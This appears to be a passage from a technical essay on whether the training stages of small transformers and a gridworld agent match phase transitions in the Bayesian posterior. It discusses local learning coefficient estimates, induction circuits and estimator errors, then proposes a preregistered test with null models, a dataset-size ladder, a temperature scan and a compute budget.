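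Lee and colleagues also studied larger language models from the public Pythia suite. The influence between tokens that continue a repeated pattern began to change at about step 128, strengthened for about 30,000 steps, and then declined. Tigges and colleagues had independently found that the induction circuit in these models forms and later weakens on a similar timescale.

This timing doesn't fit the two-phase prediction well. If the influence came from a posterior split between networks with and without the circuit, the influence should peak partway through the circuit's formation and fall once the circuit is in place. A long rise followed by a decline could instead reflect how heavily the network uses the circuit. For the language models, Lee and colleagues also used correlations between losses instead of the covariances in the theory, because correlations were more stable.

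In a separate small language model, giving extra weight to repeated patterns as the induction circuit began to form sped up its formation more than doing so earlier in training. This supports the idea that training has stages that benefit from different data, but a theory of the training dynamics alone could predict the same result. The influence results therefore bear on the antecedent claim only indirectly and do not test the order of critical sample sizes or a clock.

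### When the LLC falls

LM3, LR3, LR4 and the slow decline of the LLC in the gridworld agent's last phase don't fit the simplest reading of the hypothesis, in which each stage lowers the loss but raises complexity. Hoogland and colleagues call a full theoretical account of such stages an open problem. There are several possible explanations, which may differ from case to case.

One possible explanation is drift within a phase, which needs no Bayesian antecedent. Elliott and colleagues think the gridworld agent's decline occurs because SGD is finding simpler ways to represent the same policy, much like the motion in Larsson's theorem.

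LR3 and LR4 may be similar. The loss falls only slightly, and many weights in the final normalisation layer go to zero, which makes the output insensitive to other weights. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that this explains part of the decline. Carroll and colleagues saw a comparable decline in larger regression transformers for all values of M, which suggests that the decline has little to do with the choice between ridge regression and memorisation. But the regression model's behaviour on large inputs changed in both stages, so anyone who counts that as a phase change would have to look for an antecedent.

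Lee and colleagues also describe what they call a Type-B transition, where two phases have the same loss but the later one has a lower λ and a higher constant term. Their free energies are equal when log n = Δc/|Δλ|. With Δλ = −2 and Δc = 14, this happens at n ≈ 1,100. Raising Δc to 16 moves it to about 3,000, so a small error in the constants makes the critical sample size very uncertain.

A Type-B transition can't easily explain LM3, because the loss falls by 0.18. At n = 1,000 tokens, the constant terms would have to favour the earlier phase by at least 180 to offset the drop in loss alone. In LR3 and LR4, some weights collapse to zero, which tends to shorten the weight vector, and a Gaussian prior favours the later phase when the vector is shorter. Other weights may have grown, so one would have to calculate the whole prior term to know which phase it favours.

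The decline may also come from the estimator. In LM3, the LLC falls by only 1.57. A gradient that grew from near zero to a length of 0.58 would lower the estimate by that much without any change in the network's degeneracy. Larger weights can also lower the estimate. In many networks with normalisation layers, doubling the weights that feed into such a layer leaves the output almost unchanged and the true λ the same, but cuts the curvature in those directions to a quarter. With the regression model's settings, a direction whose curvature falls from 1 to 0.25 contributes 0.28 to the estimate instead of 0.42.

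A tester can check for both errors by measuring the gradient at each checkpoint and repeating the estimates with several tether strengths. A real decline should also remain when the tester rescales the weights in ways that don't change the function.

### Larger models and independent evidence

There is less evidence for larger models. The LLC stages were found in transformers with at most about 3 million parameters and in the gridworld agent's convolutional network. For the Pythia models, Lee and colleagues measured influence, which doesn't give the loss and λ of two competing phases. One obstacle is the compute needed to estimate the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues used about 200 hours on an A100 graphics processor to estimate it at all checkpoints of the two-layer language model. The number of sampling steps may not need to grow with the model, but each step takes about as much compute as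 a training step.

The four studies are also not independent replications of one another. Jesse Hoogland is an author of three, and the gridworld study shares two authors with both transformer studies that estimated LLCs. Other groups have observed induction heads and the temporary ridge solution, which confirms that these changes occur during training but does not confirm the Bayesian explanation. An independent team could test the most distinctive result by repeating the gridworld comparison, using its own sampler and tether strengths and defining the phases in advance.

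## Testing the hypothesis directly in a larger network

The studies of transformers and the gridworld agent followed training closely, but they sampled only near checkpoints. A direct test also has to establish which phases the whole posterior concentrates on as the dataset grows, using the same task and the same definition of a phase as the training runs. A transformer with about 11,000 parameters would be a reasonable subject because it is small enough to sample, although nobody could list its critical points. The numbers in the design below are illustrative unless a source is named.

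### A task with adjustable patterns

Natural text contains many overlapping patterns, so it is hard to change one without changing others. Synthetic sequences avoid this problem. Suppose the network reads 16 tokens and predicts the next one, which is always one of two tokens, each with a default probability of 50%. A pattern is a cue in the sequence that shifts these probabilities, for example to 60% and 40%. The cue could be a particular last token, a particular pair of tokens, or a repeat of an earlier pair, which an induction head could detect.

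The tester can then set each pattern's frequency (the share of sequences that contain the cue) separately from its strength (how far the cue shifts the odds).

Because the network predicts only one token per sequence, each sequence is one independent data point. If it predicted all 16 tokens, the tester would have to decide whether n counts tokens or sequences, and the choice would change the critical size calculated without the constant terms. With a λ gap of 2 and a loss gap of 0.001 per token, the critical size is 19,790 tokens if n counts tokens, but the equivalent of about 13,470 tokens if n counts sequences.

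Training with cross-entropy also means the tester doesn't have to choose a noise variance, which was a problem in the toy autoencoder. The tester still has to choose a prior. The main one can be a Gaussian with variance 1. Because the prior could reverse the posterior's order in linear networks, the tester can check the result with a second prior that matches the initial weights.

### Order parameters chosen in advance

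For each pattern, we can measure the log-odds that the network gives the favoured token on new sequences containing only that pattern's cue, and divide by the correct log-odds. A score of 0 means the network ignores the pattern, and a score of 1 means it has learned the pattern fully. We can call a pattern learned if its score is above 0.6 and unlearned if its score is below 0.4, and leave networks with any score in between unclassified. A phase is then a set of learned patterns, and we can classify training checkpoints and posterior samples by the same rule.

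Each phase defined this way has a definite posterior mass at every n, even if its best point is a saddle. But comparing scores can't show whether training and the posterior share critical points, because any network with clear scores belongs to some phase, whether or not its weights are near a critical point.

Hoogland and colleagues provide suitable measures for natural text. Their bigram score compares the network's predictions with how often each token follows the current one. Their n-gram score compares the loss on 1,000 common token sequences with the loss on ordinary text of the same length. A third score measures how strongly attention heads attend to the previous token, and a fourth measures how strongly they attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one.

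These scores need careful cutoffs. The bigram score worsened after the first stage because the network began to use more context and stopped predicting like a bigram table. With a single cutoff, this change would be mistaken for forgetting. The heads of the future induction circuit also began to work together before their attention patterns or the network's outputs changed measurably, so behavioural scores are better for dating the end of a circuit's formation than its beginning.

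Scores chosen in advance can also miss a phase that nobody expected. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, can help here. Carroll and colleagues applied it to the outputs of every checkpoint from every run on 512 fixed sequences. The second direction roughly separated ridge regression from the memorising solution, although the analysis had no information about either. The first two directions explained only 27.5% of the variation, so a two-dimensional plot could still fail to show a phase. A tester could analyse checkpoints and posterior samples together and look for clusters that the scores don't distinguish.

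### Recording the training stages

The tester first uses pilot runs to choose the learning rate, cutoffs and pattern frequencies, then registers these choices and excludes the pilot runs from the results. The main runs use SGD with a constant learning rate, so changes in the learning rate can't be the cause of a transition.

The tester trains 24 networks per task, using 12 datasets of 32,000 sequences and two random initialisations per dataset. This design separates variation between datasets from variation between starting weights. The tester saves checkpoints at intervals that grow in proportion to the step number, and dates a transition to the first of five consecutive checkpoints in the new phase. A phase counts as a stage if the run stays in it for at least 10% of the steps taken so far. Otherwise, the run counts as having skipped it.

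Runs that make no transition stay in the analysis, with the length of training as a lower bound on their transition time.

### Sampling at a ladder of dataset sizes

The most direct way to measure the posterior is to sample it at increasing values of n, the number of training sequences. Repeatedly doubling n from 500 to 32,000 gives seven values. For each value, the posterior is computed on the first n sequences of a dataset from the training runs.

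At every rung, some chains start from random weights and others start inside each known phase. The tester can use the phases' shares only if they are consistent across chains with different starting points.

Such a ladder can reveal abrupt changes, as it did for the polygons of Chen and colleagues and for softmax attention in *Phase Transitions in Attention*. But a coarse ladder can locate a transition only roughly. For linear attention, the formula in *Phase Transitions in Attention* puts the first transition at about 23 sequences, while the description of the experiments puts it at about 100. The only sizes tested in that range were 60 and 100.

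The doubling ladder can only show which two rungs a transition falls between. With a λ gap of 2 and a loss gap of 0.001, the posterior goes from 90% in one phase to 90% in the other between about 17,400 and 22,200 sequences, a range that contains no rung. The tester therefore has to add rungs near each crossing.

Differences between datasets make the crossing more uncertain still. For a weak pattern, the total log-likelihood gain from learning it has a standard deviation across datasets of about √(2n·|ΔL|). At n = 19,790 this is 6.3, which moves the crossing by about 7,000 sequences in either direction. Averaging the log-odds over 12 datasets reduces the uncertainty to about 2,000 sequences, or 10%.

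The choice of sampler also matters. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that the usual proofs that Langevin sampling converges to the whole posterior assume that the gradient grows no faster than linearly with distance. In a three-layer linear network, the gradient can grow as the fifth power of distance, and the sampler may diverge. For a network this small, the tester can instead use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the family that includes the NUTS sampler used on the toy autoencoder. It computes gradients on the full dataset and corrects the bias from finite step size by accepting or rejecting each proposed move, but it can still get stuck in a phase, as it did in the autoencoder.

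### Why training to convergence does not replace sampling

Training networks to convergence at each dataset size and recording which phase they reach would take much less compute. But this finds a minimum of the training loss, and the posterior also depends on the volume around each solution.

At n = 5,000, learning the same pattern, with a loss gap of 0.001 and a λ gap of 2, improves the total log-likelihood by about 5 but increases the complexity penalty by 2·log 5,000, or about 17. Networks without the pattern are therefore about 170,000 times more probable under the posterior. A network trained to convergence would usually learn the pattern anyway, because doing so lowers the training loss. The order of transitions along such a ladder would reflect what SGD can find and how well it generalises, so comparing that order with the stages of another SGD run would only compare SGD with itself.

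*Phase Transitions in Attention* avoids this problem by studying the limit in which the noise variance and the prior variance of the weights shrink together. In this limit, the posterior concentrates at its mode and the volume term becomes negligible. Training with weight decay is a search for the same mode. Agreement between trained networks and the posterior in this limit does not justify using trained networks as posterior samples in general.

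### Critical sample sizes from checkpoints

One can estimate the posterior's transitions with less compute by measuring the loss and LLC at a checkpoint on each plateau and putting the differences between the plateaus into the critical sample size formula. This method requires only short local chains, and it also works for transitions between two phases that both have negligible posterior mass.

Testing the hypothesis directly in a larger network requires more assumptions. The plateau may be a saddle, the constant terms may differ, and the tether distorts the estimates. Sampler error can also depend on the phase. In Hitchcock and Hoogland's tests, SGLD underestimated λ only at the most degenerate minima. Two samplers that adapt their steps to recent gradients tended to overestimate λ at less degenerate minima, although their estimates varied less.

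Errors of this kind are serious because the formula uses a small difference between two large numbers. Suppose λ is 40 in the earlier phase and 42 in the later one. Underestimating only the earlier value by 5% doubles the difference from 2 to 4. With a loss gap of 0.001, the predicted critical size then rises from 19,790 to about 42,640.

Before using a sampler on the transformer, the tester should try it on deep linear networks of similar size, at minima of both kinds. The adaptive samplers ranked λ values more accurately than SGLD across a wide range of step sizes. The RMSProp-scaled sampler also failed in an obvious way when its steps were too large, whereas SGLD could return a plausible but wrong value. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that adaptive samplers were also more stable than SGLD on attention heads in a four-layer transformer, where the true λ is unknown.

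### A temperature scan

The tester can also keep all N = 32,000 sequences and vary the inverse temperature β. Setting Nβ to 500, 1,000 and so on up to 32,000 gives a scan that parallels the ladder. With parallel tempering, chains at neighbouring temperatures can exchange states, so a chain stuck in one phase can move to a higher temperature, cross to another phase and return.

The scan also offers a way to compare phases when chains cannot cross at the temperature of interest. For two phases A and B,

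d(F_B − F_A)/dβ = N·(⟨L⟩_B − ⟨L⟩_A),

where ⟨L⟩ is the average training loss of samples within a phase. The tester measures the phases' shares at some low β where chains move freely, then adds up the differences in average loss as β increases. To keep each chain in its phase, the sampler rejects any move that leaves it. This gives free energies even for phases that hold almost none of the posterior, and it doesn't rely on the large-n formula. However, the chains must explore each phase thoroughly at every temperature, and errors accumulate along the scan.

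A tempered posterior on 32,000 sequences averages over more data than an ordinary posterior on Nβ sequences, so the random part of the log-likelihood difference is only √β times as large. At Nβ = 19,790, its standard deviation between datasets is about 4.9 instead of 6.3. The scan therefore locates the average crossing more precisely but understates how much the crossing varies between datasets of the smaller size.

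The temperature scan doesn't save compute per step either. When every gradient uses the full dataset, seven temperatures take about 3.5 times as much compute as seven rungs of the dataset-size ladder. A sensible compromise is to run the ladder on every task and the scan on a few, to see whether temperature is a good substitute for dataset size n in this network.

### Interventions that separate training from the posterior

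Most of the existing evidence would look similar if training resembled the posterior only by coincidence. An intervention is more informative if the two explanations predict different effects.

Doubling a pattern's frequency does not separate the Bayesian account from training theory, because both predict that the transition will come about twice as early. In the Bayesian account, doubling the frequency doubles the loss gap. With a λ gap of 2, n/log n then falls from 2,000 to 1,000, and the critical sample size falls from about 19,790 to 9,118. In linear networks, the time to learn a mode is inversely proportional to its input variance, which plays the role of frequency here, so training theory predicts that the transition will happen in half the time.

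Changing the strength does separate them. The gradient that starts the learning is proportional to how far the cue shifts the probability from 50%, which is 0.1 for odds of 60:40 and 0.2 for 70:30. The loss reduction is roughly proportional to the square of that shift, so it is about four times larger at 70:30 (0.0823 per sequence containing the cue) than at 60:40 (0.0201). The linear network has the same distinction between aw and aw².

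The table gives the predictions for five settings, assuming that the λ gap stays at 2, the constants are equal and the free energy formula applies. The training column omits a small logarithmic correction.

| Frequency | Odds | Relative training time | Critical sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60:40 | 1 | 19,790 |
| 10% | 60:40 | 0.5 | 9,118 |
| 5% | 70:30 | 0.5 | about 4,070 |
| 2.5% | 70:30 | 1 | about 8,900 |
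| 1.25% | 70:30 | 2 | about 19,300 |

The first and last settings have almost the same critical sample size, so any rule that converts sample size n into training time predicts the same time for both. Training theory predicts that the last setting will take twice as long as the first. The first and fourth settings provide the reverse test, with equal training times but critical sample sizes that differ by more than a factor of two.

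A stronger pattern also needs larger weights, which raises the prior term. The tester should therefore adjust the frequency until the sampled critical sizes match, instead of relying on the formula.

Varying the sequence length L would also test the hypothesis. For linear attention with long sequences, *Phase Transitions in Attention* derives a critical size for the first transition that does not depend on L, and one for the later change to copying that grows as L^(3/2). It also cites an analysis of a simplified two-layer transformer in which the corresponding stages of training take time proportional to L and L². Doubling L would then double the first training time and quadruple the second, but leave the first critical size unchanged and multiply the second by about 2.8.

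The posterior result assumes that the noise variance grows in proportion to L. If the variance stays constant, the same formulas give factors of 0.5 and 1.4. The training times grow faster under either assumption. However, the two calculations concern different networks, so a fair test would have to derive or measure both results in the same network.

Carroll and colleagues' intervention was harder to interpret, because adding more regression rules changed both the loss gap and λ.

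### Null models

Testing the order claim also requires tasks in which simpler explanations predict a different order. Two null models are especially relevant. In one, training first learns the pattern with the largest initial gradient. In the other, it first learns the pattern that reduces the loss most, regardless of complexity.

Each task contains two patterns, so there are four phases: neither pattern learned, only the first learned, only the second learned, or both learned. The posterior normally passes through one of the single-pattern phases and skips the other. The test is whether training stalls in that same phase or in the one the posterior skips.

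The first group of six tasks varies the strength of the patterns. For example, pattern A appears in 30% of sequences with odds of 55:45, and pattern B appears in 2% with odds of 80:20. The initial gradient is 2.5 times as large for A as for B, but learning B reduces the loss 2.6 times as much as learning A. With a λ gap of 2 for each pattern, the critical sizes are about 12,570 for A and 4,350 for B.

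The other six tasks vary the complexity of the patterns. Pattern C depends on one token, while pattern D depends on a combination of two tokens, neither of which is informative alone. Learning D reduces the loss 1.5 times as much as learning C. If the pilot shows that the λ gap for D is, say, three times as large as for C, then C should appear in the posterior first. The initial-gradient rule predicts the same order in training, because D gives almost no gradient at the start.

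| Tasks | Largest initial gradient | Largest loss reduction | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying strength | A first | B first | B first |
| Varying complexity | C first | D first | C first |

Each null model can match the posterior in only one group. Before starting the main training runs, the tester has to confirm the last column by sampling and replace any task in which the posterior's order is uncertain. If the posterior learns A first under the prior that matches the initial weights, the first group cannot distinguish the hypothesis from training theory under that prior.

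### How many runs, and of what

Running more seeds on one task makes its training order more certain, but it doesn't provide more tests of the theory. If the posterior predicts that B comes first and all 24 runs learn B first, that is still only one correct prediction, and a coin flip would be right half the time. The strength of the evidence for the order claim therefore depends mainly on the number of tasks.

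Within a task, we can require at least 18 of the 24 runs to show the same order. If both orders were equally likely, a given order would appear in 18 or more runs about 1.1% of the time. We can also require training to match the posterior in at least five of the six tasks in each group, which would happen by chance about 1.2% of the time if each task were a coin flip. If the hypothesis gave the correct order in 95% of tasks, it would pass about 94% of the time. If it were right in only 80%, it would pass about 43% of the time, so a failure would not be strong evidence against a looser version of the hypothesis.

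The clock test compares times and needs more runs per setting. Suppose the logarithm of the transition time has a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs, and we count two settings as equal if the 95% interval for the ratio of their times lies between 0.8 and 1.25. Two settings with exactly equal times would then have about a 46% chance of passing with 24 runs per setting, and about a 91% chance with 48.

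To calculate error bars, the tester can resample whole datasets, then the initialisations and chains within each dataset. Treating every posterior sample as independent would make them far too narrow, since thousands of samples may come from one chain in one phase.

### A decision rule

The tester should register a separate rule for each claim, because one experiment can support one claim and refute another. If SGD learns A first in the example above, both of its transitions have Bayesian antecedents, but the antecedents occur in the opposite order, at about 12,570 sequences for the first transition and 4,350 for the second.

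| Claim | Agreement | Disagreement | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antecedents | For every transition made by at least a quarter of a task's runs, the free energies cross in the right direction between 500 and 32,000 sequences | For at least one such transition, the later phase has clearly lower free energy at every rung | Chains from different starts disagree and the scan can't resolve it, or the earlier phase still leads at 32,000 |
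| Order | Training matches the posterior in at least five of six tasks in both groups | It matches in two or fewer tasks in either group | Any other result, or more than one task per group without a clear order |
| Clock | The settings with equal critical sizes have a time ratio whose interval lies within 0.8 to 1.25 | The whole interval lies outside that range | The interval includes 0.8 or 1.25, or the critical sizes don't match |

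In the antecedent claim, "clearly" means that the 95% interval for the free energy difference excludes zero. A disagreement refutes the universal version of the hypothesis for the registered prior and range. Someone could still propose a crossing below 500 sequences, but they would have to show that the phases are distinct there.

The test has to allow a result of "no verdict", because chains are likely to get stuck at the upper end of the ladder. If stuck chains counted as support when they started in the predicted phase, the hypothesis could hardly fail the test.

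### An illustrative budget

The design has 12 tasks for the order claim and five settings for the clock. A transformer with 11,000 parameters needs about 1 million arithmetic operations to process a 16-token sequence and compute its gradient. Suppose one GPU running many chains in parallel handles 2 million sequences per second, or 7.2 billion per hour.

On the ladder, each task has 12 datasets and six chains per dataset. Two chains start from random weights, and the other four are divided among the known phases. Every chain uses 100,000 full-dataset gradients per rung. Two extra rungs of about 20,000 sequences help locate the crossings.

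| Part | Amount | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 528 runs of 100,000 steps, batch size 256 | 2 |
| LLC estimates | 3 checkpoints per run, 4 chains, 3 tether strengths, 5,000 steps each | 3 |
| Ladder | 17 tasks or settings, 9 rungs | 1,760 |
| Ladder with the second prior | 3 tasks | 310 |
| Temperature scan | 3 tasks, 7 temperatures | 670 |
| Total | | about 2,750 |

The experiment would take about a week on 16 GPUs, not counting the pilot. By comparison, *Phase Transitions in Attention* reports about 100 hours on H100 GPUs for a one-layer network. Sampling the posterior would take nearly all of the experiment's compute, so extra training seeds would add little to the total, but extra posterior tasks would add a lot.

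The λ gap is the least certain figure in the budget. If learning a pattern raises λ by 10 instead of 2, the critical size for a loss gap of 0.001 increases from 19,790 to about 116,700, well beyond the end of the ladder. The pilot should first estimate the free energies for a few patterns. The tester can then make the patterns more frequent or stronger, or extend the ladder. If chains from different starts still disagree after 100,000 gradients at the middle rungs, a smaller network would be a better use of the remaining budget than more seeds.
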